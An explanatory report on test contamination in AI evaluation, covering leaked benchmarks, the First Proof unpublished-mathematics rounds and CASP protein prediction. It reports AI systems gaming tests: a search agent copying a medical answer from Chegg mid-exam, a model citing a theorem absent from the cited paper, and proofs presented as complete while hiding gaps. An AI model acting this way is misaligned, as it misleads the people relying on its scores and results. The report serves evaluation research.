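# Testing AI on unpublished, private and future material to rule out contamination

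## What is test contamination, and which kinds of material rule it out?

A test of an AI model is contaminated when the model has learned from, or can look up, the test's questions, answers or close copies of them, so that its score overstates its ability. The developer of a language model often cannot tell whether this has happened, because the model has learned from a large part of the public internet, and the best-known tests are on the internet too. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking, which let anyone compare models.

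Researchers have tried to avoid contamination by testing models on questions with answers the models cannot have been exposed to: unpublished mathematical results, events that have not yet happened, newly written competition problems, and problem sets that their owners keep secret. How well each kind of material rules out contamination depends on how test questions get into a model.

### How test questions get into a model

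A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (roughly a word or part of one) from what comes before it. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Post-training uses smaller and more carefully chosen material, consisting of good answers to imitate and tasks where a checker scores the model's attempts and the software reinforces those that scored well.

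The training cutoff is the date after which the developer collected no more training material. A question written after that date cannot be in the training data, at least not word for word. The cutoff has to cover both pretraining and post-training. If the pretraining text stops in January but the post-training tasks date from June, the cutoff that matters is June.

According to Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, public test sets turn up in code repositories, forums and derivative datasets within months of release, and even tests with restricted access get into training data when developers merge datasets or train one model on the outputs of another. Developers also sometimes include test questions by mistake. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*,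 searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its makers publish. Outsiders can't run this search on a closed model. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's post-training data. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

### Four ways a model can already have the answer

The plainest case of contamination is when the training data contains the exact question and its answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu, on HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems. They gave the model a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next four problems in order, each with the official solution, and reproduced a typo ("examble") from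 the original. Across the whole test, it reproduced both the full question and the full solution for 96% of the problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9%. A rate of 96% is hard to explain unless the test was in the training data. A low rate is weaker evidence that the test was absent, since a model can learn from a question and still not reproduce it on demand.

A model may instead have learned from a close copy. One problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, calls for a function that flattens a nested list. In Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that standard, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces,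 a site for programming contests. Developers filter their data, but mostly by searching for shared strings of text, and the best single filter the team tried removed only 6.5% of these copies. Whether all of this counts as contamination is debatable, since flattening a list is a textbook exercise that any human programmer has seen too.

In other cases, the test item itself may never have leaked, but its answer has been published elsewhere in different words. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and for each one the model must write a code change that passes hidden tests. For one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 got it right,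 and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, a change described in Django's public release notes. Cleaning the training data does little to prevent this because, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out, discussions and fragments of solutions remain after the original questions are removed. The risk is greater with research questions, since a result that its author believes is new may be in an old paper under another name.

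A model with web access can also find the answer during the test, in which case the training cutoff gives no protection. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that was partway through a medical exam question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg, found the answer and dropped its own reasoning. *Search-Time Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that search agents found copies of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, with its answers for about 3% of questions.

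### How much contamination changes scores

For most real models, nobody outside the company knows what was in the training data, so the clearest evidence comes from researchers who contaminate models on purpose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), using MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

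With up to about 10 copies in the training text, the models scored close to zero, about the same as the uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. Going by the paper's token counts, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and about a fifth for the smallest, which is heavy contamination. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Scores fell back to the baseline in both cases, so the models had not gained any mathematical ability.

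The scores hide an earlier effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the test, a number that shrinks as the model gives the correct text a higher probability. They fitted the usual curve for how loss falls as the computation spent on training, C, goes up:

loss = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation was used. Its estimated value was 3.594 without contamination and 0.035 with 316 copies of the test. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below the uncontaminated estimate of E, although their scores hardly changed. These estimates are extrapolated from small models, which have no real mathematical ability to combine with recall, so the thresholds of 10 and 100 copies should not be applied to large commercial systems.

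For those systems, the standard approach is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It is modeled on GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. Human annotators wrote the new problems without help from any language model, and the team matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. Other annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old (4.4 against 4.1 on average). So if a model did worse on GSM1k, harder problems were probably not the reason.

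Zhang and colleagues lowered their estimate of the drop as they revised the paper. The first version, from May 2024, used 1,250 problems and reported drops in accuracy of up to 13%. The final version, from November 2024, used 1,205 problems and reported drops of up to 8%. Between the two, the team noticed that the default limit of 256 tokens per answer cut some models off in the middle of their working, and raised it to 1,000. That probably accounts for some of the difference, though the set of problems had also changed. Al-Lawati and colleagues still used the older figure in 2026.

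The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. The same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two weak models whose training data predates GSM8k, as one would expect if the other models' drops came from familiarity with the old test. Even the models that dropped could often do the arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Memorized test items explained only part of the gap. The drop tended to be larger in models that assigned a high probability to the GSM8k text, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had collected training problems similar to the test, or had picked whichever version of their model scored best on it.

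More recent results are less comforting. Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores of four pretrained models on 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question that a model could recite. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. Memorization must account for less than ERNIE's full 16.6-point drop, because the model could surely have solved some of those questions anyway. The same team tested two finished models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

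There are also signs of leaks in post-training. The researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list the instructions it had received for each of 66 tasks, and an automatic judge compared the lists with the real instructions. On 34 tasks, the list included a rule that appears only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 tasks for the model's predecessor. A model could have learned one of these rules, the vocal ranges for a four-part chorale, from any harmony textbook, but the jump from 6 tasks to 34 is harder to explain by general knowledge.

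A test can also understate a model's ability, sometimes even when it is contaminated. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or task descriptions from it. The company had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, including many tests that reject correct code. Developers use scores like these to decide whether a model is safe to release and with what safeguards, so an inflated score can lead them to hold back a harmless model or lead customers to trust it with work it cannot do. A deflated score is more dangerous because a developer may release a model without noticing what it can do.

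### Material that a model cannot have met

Unpublished material consists of questions or results that their authors know but that have never appeared in print, online or in a public talk. The test First Proof, for example, draws on mathematicians' unpublished work. Such material is protected because few people know the answers and those people keep them private. Some of it is embargoed, meaning that it has a set release date and the test has to finish before then. In either case, the material works only once, because later models may learn from it after it is published.

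A private set is a group of problems that its owner keeps secret so that it can be reused. It also depends on few people knowing the answers, but it has to stay secret for years, even though the questions are sent to every model tested. GSM1k began as a private set, and to test commercial models, the team had to send the problems to the companies that run those models and trust them not to train on the problems. The team kept back a few finished problems in case the companies did. A related term, held-out set, means the part of a test that its owner withholds from someone who has seen the rest, often a developer or a funder.

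Competition problems written after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data, and the organizers need to keep them secret only until the contest begins. Such problems rule out contamination only if the cutoff date is right and the problems are truly new.

A future-resolving question, such as who will win an election next month, has no answer yet when the model responds, so the answer cannot leak. Waiting for the outcome is slow, so researchers often run a backtest instead, using events that have already happened but fall after the model's training cutoff. A backtest loses the main advantage of future-resolving questions because the answers are already on the web, and its reliability depends on how well the model is kept from seeing them.

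Al-Lawati and colleagues object that outsiders cannot easily verify a private test, and that constantly renewed tests make it hard to compare models over the years. They would prefer to publish tests in an encoded form that a model can answer but cannot learn from, though this is still a proposal.

All four kinds of material deal well with the first case above, where the exact question is in the training data. They protect much less against close copies and answers already published in different words, because a new question can still resemble an old one. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, including the one left out of training. When they diluted the copies to 4 in every 10,000 training items, a rate they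 had estimated from real training data, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.

The effect was smaller on other benchmarks and mostly did not carry over to related tests, although the comparison test for MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that an improvement would barely have shown. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, even rewording a problem wiped out the gains, but those models were at least twenty times smaller and had learned little beyond the text itself. A larger model can learn the pattern behind a set of problems, which gives it an advantage on any new problem that follows the pattern, even one that nobody else has seen.

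## How well do AI systems solve problems taken from mathematicians' unpublished work?

Mathematicians prove many small results on the way to a large one, and until the paper comes out, only they and their collaborators know the proofs. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians made public in February 2026, tests AI systems on such results. In the organizers' own trials that month, publicly available models solved two of ten problems. The best system solved six of ten new problems in June and nine of another ten in October. The organizers changed the rules and allowed longer proofs during this period, so the three scores are not exactly comparable.

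### February 2026: an open experiment

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) drew its first ten questions from the organizers' own research, using problems they had solved but not yet published. They did this because models had become so good at searching the literature and at translating questions from one form to another that a correct answer might show only that the model had found it somewhere. The organizers saw these ten questions as a preliminary experiment, from which they hoped to develop a formal benchmark.

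The questions came from fields as different as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used in longer proofs, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The organizers set that limit to suit the AI systems of the time and acknowledged that many of the questions were too minor to publish on their own.

Question 6, for example, is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. If each point v has a number x(v), the edge between points u and v has the value (x(u) − x(v))². A set of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers are, the values of the edges inside the set add up to at most ε times the total for all edges. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph with n points has, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light set of at least c·ε·n points. A student can understand this in a few minutes, but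 a proof has to cover every graph.

The organizers posted the questions publicly and put the encrypted answers on their website. They released the answers about a week later, on February 13. Until then, anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with full internet access.

Before settling on the ten questions, the organizers tried roughly 20 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and excluded any for which a model found an earlier answer the authors had not known about. They gave the models one attempt at each question, with no follow-up, though they expected that some coaching would have produced better answers. The Sociable, a technology news site, reported that models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but that experts who read the proofs found only two correct.

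AI companies did better with models that the public could not use. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an internal model attempted all ten problems, and at least five of its proofs (for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first believed its proof for question 2 was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind also reported better results than those of the public models.

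It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI's model did alone. The model was still in training, and James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it solved questions 9 and 10 first, then 6, and then 4 two days later. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and relayed its work to and from ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts, which matters because judging which proof is right is a large part of the work. OpenAI acknowledged that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

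Some of the other submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations that mathematicians checked along the way. Castelvecchi pointed out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (*Nature*, 2026) that nobody could independently check that people had not helped. The February results are therefore some evidence of what experts and an unreleased model can do together in a week, but much weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

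### June 2026: the organizers run the test

For the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They asked mathematicians in many fields for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor wrote out the full proof, which another expert checked. Contributors also explained in advance what was new in the argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find, so that readers could later compare the AI's answers with what the contributors had expected.

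In late April, the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to remove any that a model could solve by a standard approach or by finding a nearby proof. The trials had a 30-minute limit and ran under zero data retention, meaning that the provider did not store the questions. Two problems were dropped, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organizers chose, so the ten were hard for AI by selection. The contributors did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available under zero data retention and was later tested on the ten problems.

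Systems could enter only if they relied on models that were publicly available by May 28. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further contact. For each one, the organizers started a fresh rented server under their own account, copied in the code and the problems, collected the results and logs, and shut the server down. The servers had internet access so that they could call the models and fetch papers and other documents. The organizers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed" because they controlled the machines.

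The rule about public models excluded Google's specialized mathematics system, Aletheia, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the June scores are probably lower than the leading companies could have achieved at the time.

Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt to write a complete and rigorous proof. The other three were harnesses, software that calls a model repeatedly, divides up the work and checks the answers. ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and also used Google's and Anthropic's models. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built its harness on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, and a Princeton team built one called Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

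Two or three experts reviewed each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the organizers combined the reports into a single verdict. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and failed if it needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The organizers told the experts not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad writing or missing citations.

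| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor revisions | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
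| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor revisions | Flawless | Minor revisions |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |
| **Passes** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
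| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

The figure for Momus is an estimate from list prices. Its team reported that technical faults corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so Momus may be more capable than its single pass suggests.

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did on its own, at about 40 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT alone had failed (3 and 5). It spent $215 in total on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, all of which ChatGPT could solve alone, and nearly $3,000 on the other five problems it answered, of which it passed only 3 and 5. The most expensive was Problem 4, where it spent $951 and failed. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, worries that future grant proposals will include large sums for buying tokens from technology companies.

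The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on Problem 4, at a third of his working time, and no system came close to solving it. Lauren Williams, another organizer, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems "tended to just be further away" from the published literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought the systems lacked one critical idea on some problems, and on others had the right approach but could not complete the details.

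The failed proofs could be quite convincing. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's own papers. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it does not appear in the paper. More generally, the referees found that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments".

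A pass did not always mean a complete solution either. Problem 3 can be stated using coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. Nobody has the full answer, and the authors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10^(−46). ProofCouncil showed that it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k. It also proved a family of cases that appears to be new (p = 2/k, for k of at least 6). It missed what the authors considered their main idea, a link to an older conjecture, but the referees still judged its mathematics correct and novel.

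### Did the best June system solve six problems or seven?

ProofCouncil solved six problems in June, based on a count of the published verdicts. Castelvecchi also gives six, but Scientific American gives "six or seven". In an October press release, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June.

Problem 6 is a more likely source of the uncertainty than borderline proofs, the explanation given in Scientific American, because no referee recommended a pass on any of the three problems that ProofCouncil answered and failed. Repeated errors from OpenAI's servers kept ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues found it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned an "essentially flawless" there, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT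 on every other problem. Crediting ProofCouncil with Problem 6 would bring its total to seven. Alternatively, the press release may have confused ProofCouncil's total with the number of problems that at least one system passed, which is also seven. Either way, ProofCouncil gained three problems between June and October.

### Problem 2: an unpublished question with a published relative

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed Problem 2, which concerns Möbius bands. A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and glued together at the ends. For a strip one unit wide, a 1977 conjecture put the lower limit on its length at √3, or about 1.73 units. Schwartz worked on the conjecture off and on for about four years and proved it in a paper published in 2025.

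For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper, which bends but does not stretch, with a band of flat triangles whose corners all lie on the edges of the strip. As each triangle moves into position, the side along the edge of the strip gets shorter and the two sides that cross the strip get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit, meaning that no band of this kind can be shorter than √3, but some come arbitrarily close to it.

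To show that the band cannot be shorter than √3, Schwartz uses a topological theorem to find two straight lines across the strip that end up in the same plane and at right angles to each other, without crossing. Both lines get longer on the way, and comparing their final positions with their starting positions on the flat strip gives the bound. To show that the bound is the best possible, Schwartz slightly adjusts a strip of length √3 that folds flat into a triangle.

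Schwartz worded the problem so that a system could not just cite the 2025 theorem. It would need to find its own proof, or recognize that the paper was relevant, understand its argument and adapt it to the new kind of band. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might need years. A correct solution that looked nothing like the earlier proof would leave Schwartz "wildly impressed".

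ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all adapted Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited the paper only as background to the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed the paper closely. All three passed because their mathematics was sound, though the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's proof immediately if a person had submitted it. Momus failed because it applied the 2025 theorem directly, which does not work because the triangles stretch. The only real surprise was a band that ProofCouncil built from six triangles in the second half of its proof, which impressed the referees.

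The question was new, and there is no sign that its answer had leaked, but most of the answer was already in print in a slightly different form. The three passes are good evidence that AI systems can recognize a relevant proof and adapt it to a new setting, which is a large part of what mathematicians do, but weak evidence that the systems could have come up with the central idea. Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that, across the batch, systems did best on problems that resembled results in the literature.

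### Problem 5: a different route to the answer

Problem 5 is better evidence of originality. Imagine a string with both ends fixed, while random noise shakes every point of it at every moment. Wherever the string is at height zero, it also gets a push, always in the same direction. Its height u at position x and time t follows the equation

∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + Ẇ

The term with ∂²u/∂x² smooths the string, Ẇ is the noise, and δ₀(u) is the push, which is infinitely strong at height zero and absent everywhere else. The string may eventually settle into an equilibrium, where it keeps moving but the probability of finding it in any given shape no longer changes. The problem was to prove or disprove that at most one such equilibrium exists.

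Mathematicians have several standard ways to prove this kind of statement, but they work only when the push varies less abruptly with height. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti first discussed the problem as a group in October 2025 and had a proof by January 2026, after four to five weeks of work. They showed, roughly, that the string's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting shape. To control the push, they needed estimates from a stochastic sewing lemma, which is not a standard tool in the field. Mattingly wrote that the proof required the right mix of people, because some had the idea for the equilibrium argument and others knew how to get the estimates.

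ProofCouncil also used a sewing lemma, but differently. It first bounded the effect of the push and found it small enough to treat as a minor disturbance of an ordinary noisy string with no push, whose equilibrium is well understood. It then proved that any collection of shapes with probability zero in this simpler equilibrium also has probability zero for the original string after a finite time. This step is somewhat stronger than the corresponding one in the authors' proof, which concerns only the long run. A classical argument then shows that there can be only one equilibrium. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

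ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its proof of Problem 5 as complete, but it cited a published result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Closing that gap is the whole difficulty of the problem, and the organizers noted that a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error. The UCLA harness and Momus marked their proofs as incomplete.

ProofCouncil's main tool already existed, but so did the authors'. Unlike in the Möbius band problem, there was no published proof of a closely related theorem to follow. Problem 9, which asked for a way to interpret certain coefficients as counts of combinatorial objects, offers some further evidence against a leak. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each gave a different correct interpretation, none of which matched the authors'. If the answer had leaked, at least one system would probably have given the authors' version.

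### October 2026: nine out of ten

For the third round, the organizers raised the limit on the human proofs from 8 pages to 12, and the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organizers also introduced negative scores, so that submitting nothing would be better than submitting a wrong proof. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that correctness scores run from −1 to 1, a missing answer scores 0, and a proof counts as correct if the referees' scores average 0.5 or more.

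First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five systems, again giving each 24 hours and no human input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on its own, and Anthropic provided Siege, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5. ProofCouncil returned with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The MerLean harness used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Humanize ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first model in the test with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

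ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Every problem had at least one correct solution. Siege submitted solutions to only five problems and got three right. Under the new scoring, holding back on the other five was sensible if its proofs would have been wrong, but a count of correct answers treats a missing proof the same as a wrong one.

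The test cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $117 for OpenAI's model in June. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed but failed one about geodesic boundaries that Astra solved. A harness does not reliably improve on its underlying model. MerLean, which had access to GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, and in June the UCLA harness did no better than its base model. Only ProofCouncil has beaten the model it mainly relies on, which it did in both rounds.

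Humanize cost about $2,000, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. The referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months that the research organization Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May. One entry is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the harness may be partly responsible for the result and nobody tested Kimi K3 on its own. However, only a very bad harness could account for the whole difference between zero and seven.

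The systems' writing and citation had improved less than their mathematics. The referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

The June and October results are hard to compare because the problems were new and the scoring had changed. The progress is probably still real, since the human proofs could be 50% longer in October and OpenAI's model solved more problems for less than a third of the cost. First Proof plans its fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight and closed systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

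Other groups can try the problems once they are public, but their results are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues, mostly at UCLA, ran a new harness called Ansatz on the October problems with web access turned off, and it recorded solutions to nine of them. A language model had checked the proofs, but no expert had graded them.

### What the test leaves out

In all three rounds, a mathematician had already decided what to prove before the AI systems started. In the February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues call finding the proof the final and most clearly specified stage of research. Much of the important work comes earlier, in working out what the question is and building a theory in which someone can answer it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard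 Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". In June, the organizers wrote that they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

Unlike most researchers, the systems were working on questions that somebody had already answered, at least partly, in a few pages. Several problems also asked for a proof of a given statement, which revealed that the statement was true. A mathematician with a new lemma often does not know whether it is true, and may spend weeks trying to prove something false. Momus did this on a small scale in June, when it tried to prove false statements in Problems 1 and 8.

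First Proof's page limits also exclude long proofs, so it cannot test how well AI handles them. Other work suggests that AI systems can do more than prove lemmas. Jiang and colleagues used Ansatz to prove the Jamison caterpillar conjecture, a 1980s statement about tree-shaped networks, and the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Success is much rarer on open problems, though. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, five AI models attempted 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. On First Proof's October problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven out of ten for $36 in total. Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of problems, because a mathematician had already solved each of First Proof's problems in 12 pages or less.

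## Can unpublished experiments and new papers test scientific judgement?

Scientists, like the mathematicians behind First Proof, often know a result for months before they publish it. Unpublished experiments can therefore test scientific judgement, the ability to predict what an experiment will show or which of several ideas will work. Marking is usually easier than in mathematics, because predictions can be checked against the measurements. The oldest test of this kind began more than 30 years ago and concerns the shapes of proteins.

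### CASP: predicting structures before anyone publishes them

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is routine, but measuring the shape can take months of laboratory work or longer. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, tests how well computer methods predict the shape from the sequence.

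The organizers ask laboratories for structures they are about to solve and expect to make public soon. Until the predictions are in, CASP requires the laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. The organizers then publish the sequences, and anyone can register and submit predicted structures. For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) planned to release sequences from late April to the end of July, and the prediction season was over by September 11. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements and may not compete in any part of the contest they assess. Some laboratories are still working on a structure when its sequence is published, so nobody knows that structure yet.

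CASP became famous in 2020, when AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, won the fourteenth round. The main score for single proteins, GDT, is the average percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4. The organizers concluded that many of the computed structures from that round rivalled experimental ones in accuracy. The secrecy mattered because AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, so a high score on published structures could have been partly due to recall.

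The 2022 round brought a similar jump for complexes of several proteins bound together, but the 2024 round suggested a plateau. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reported that predicting the fold of a single protein domain, a compact unit within a protein, was nearly solved. Each fold in the test was predicted correctly by at least one group.

CASP has responded by looking for harder proteins. Its rule of thumb for 2026 was that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can already predict it well. As in First Proof, leaving out what current systems can solve keeps the test useful but makes scores hard to compare between rounds, because the average score can fall even as methods improve.

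The latest round ended with a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their candidate structures. It came first for single proteins and for immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. The result for immune complexes could be important because CASP had called them a major failure area for deep learning. However, the article gives only rankings, and a team can rank first with poor predictions if the other teams' predictions are worse.

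A secret structure is new, but it can still resemble published ones. Proteins evolve from one another, and related proteins usually have similar shapes, so a method can often work out a secret structure from a published relative. The organizers therefore ask for targets with no known relatives. In the 2024 round and a later contest, deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, and both failed badly when no related structure was available.

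General-purpose AI agents depend on existing knowledge in a similar way. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at choosing their best attempt.

### Predicting how people will respond in an experiment

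Social scientists often test a message by showing it to some people and not to others, then asking both groups the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). The experiments used representative samples of Americans and measured 476 effects, with about 105,000 participants in total. The researchers had registered their plans for each experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

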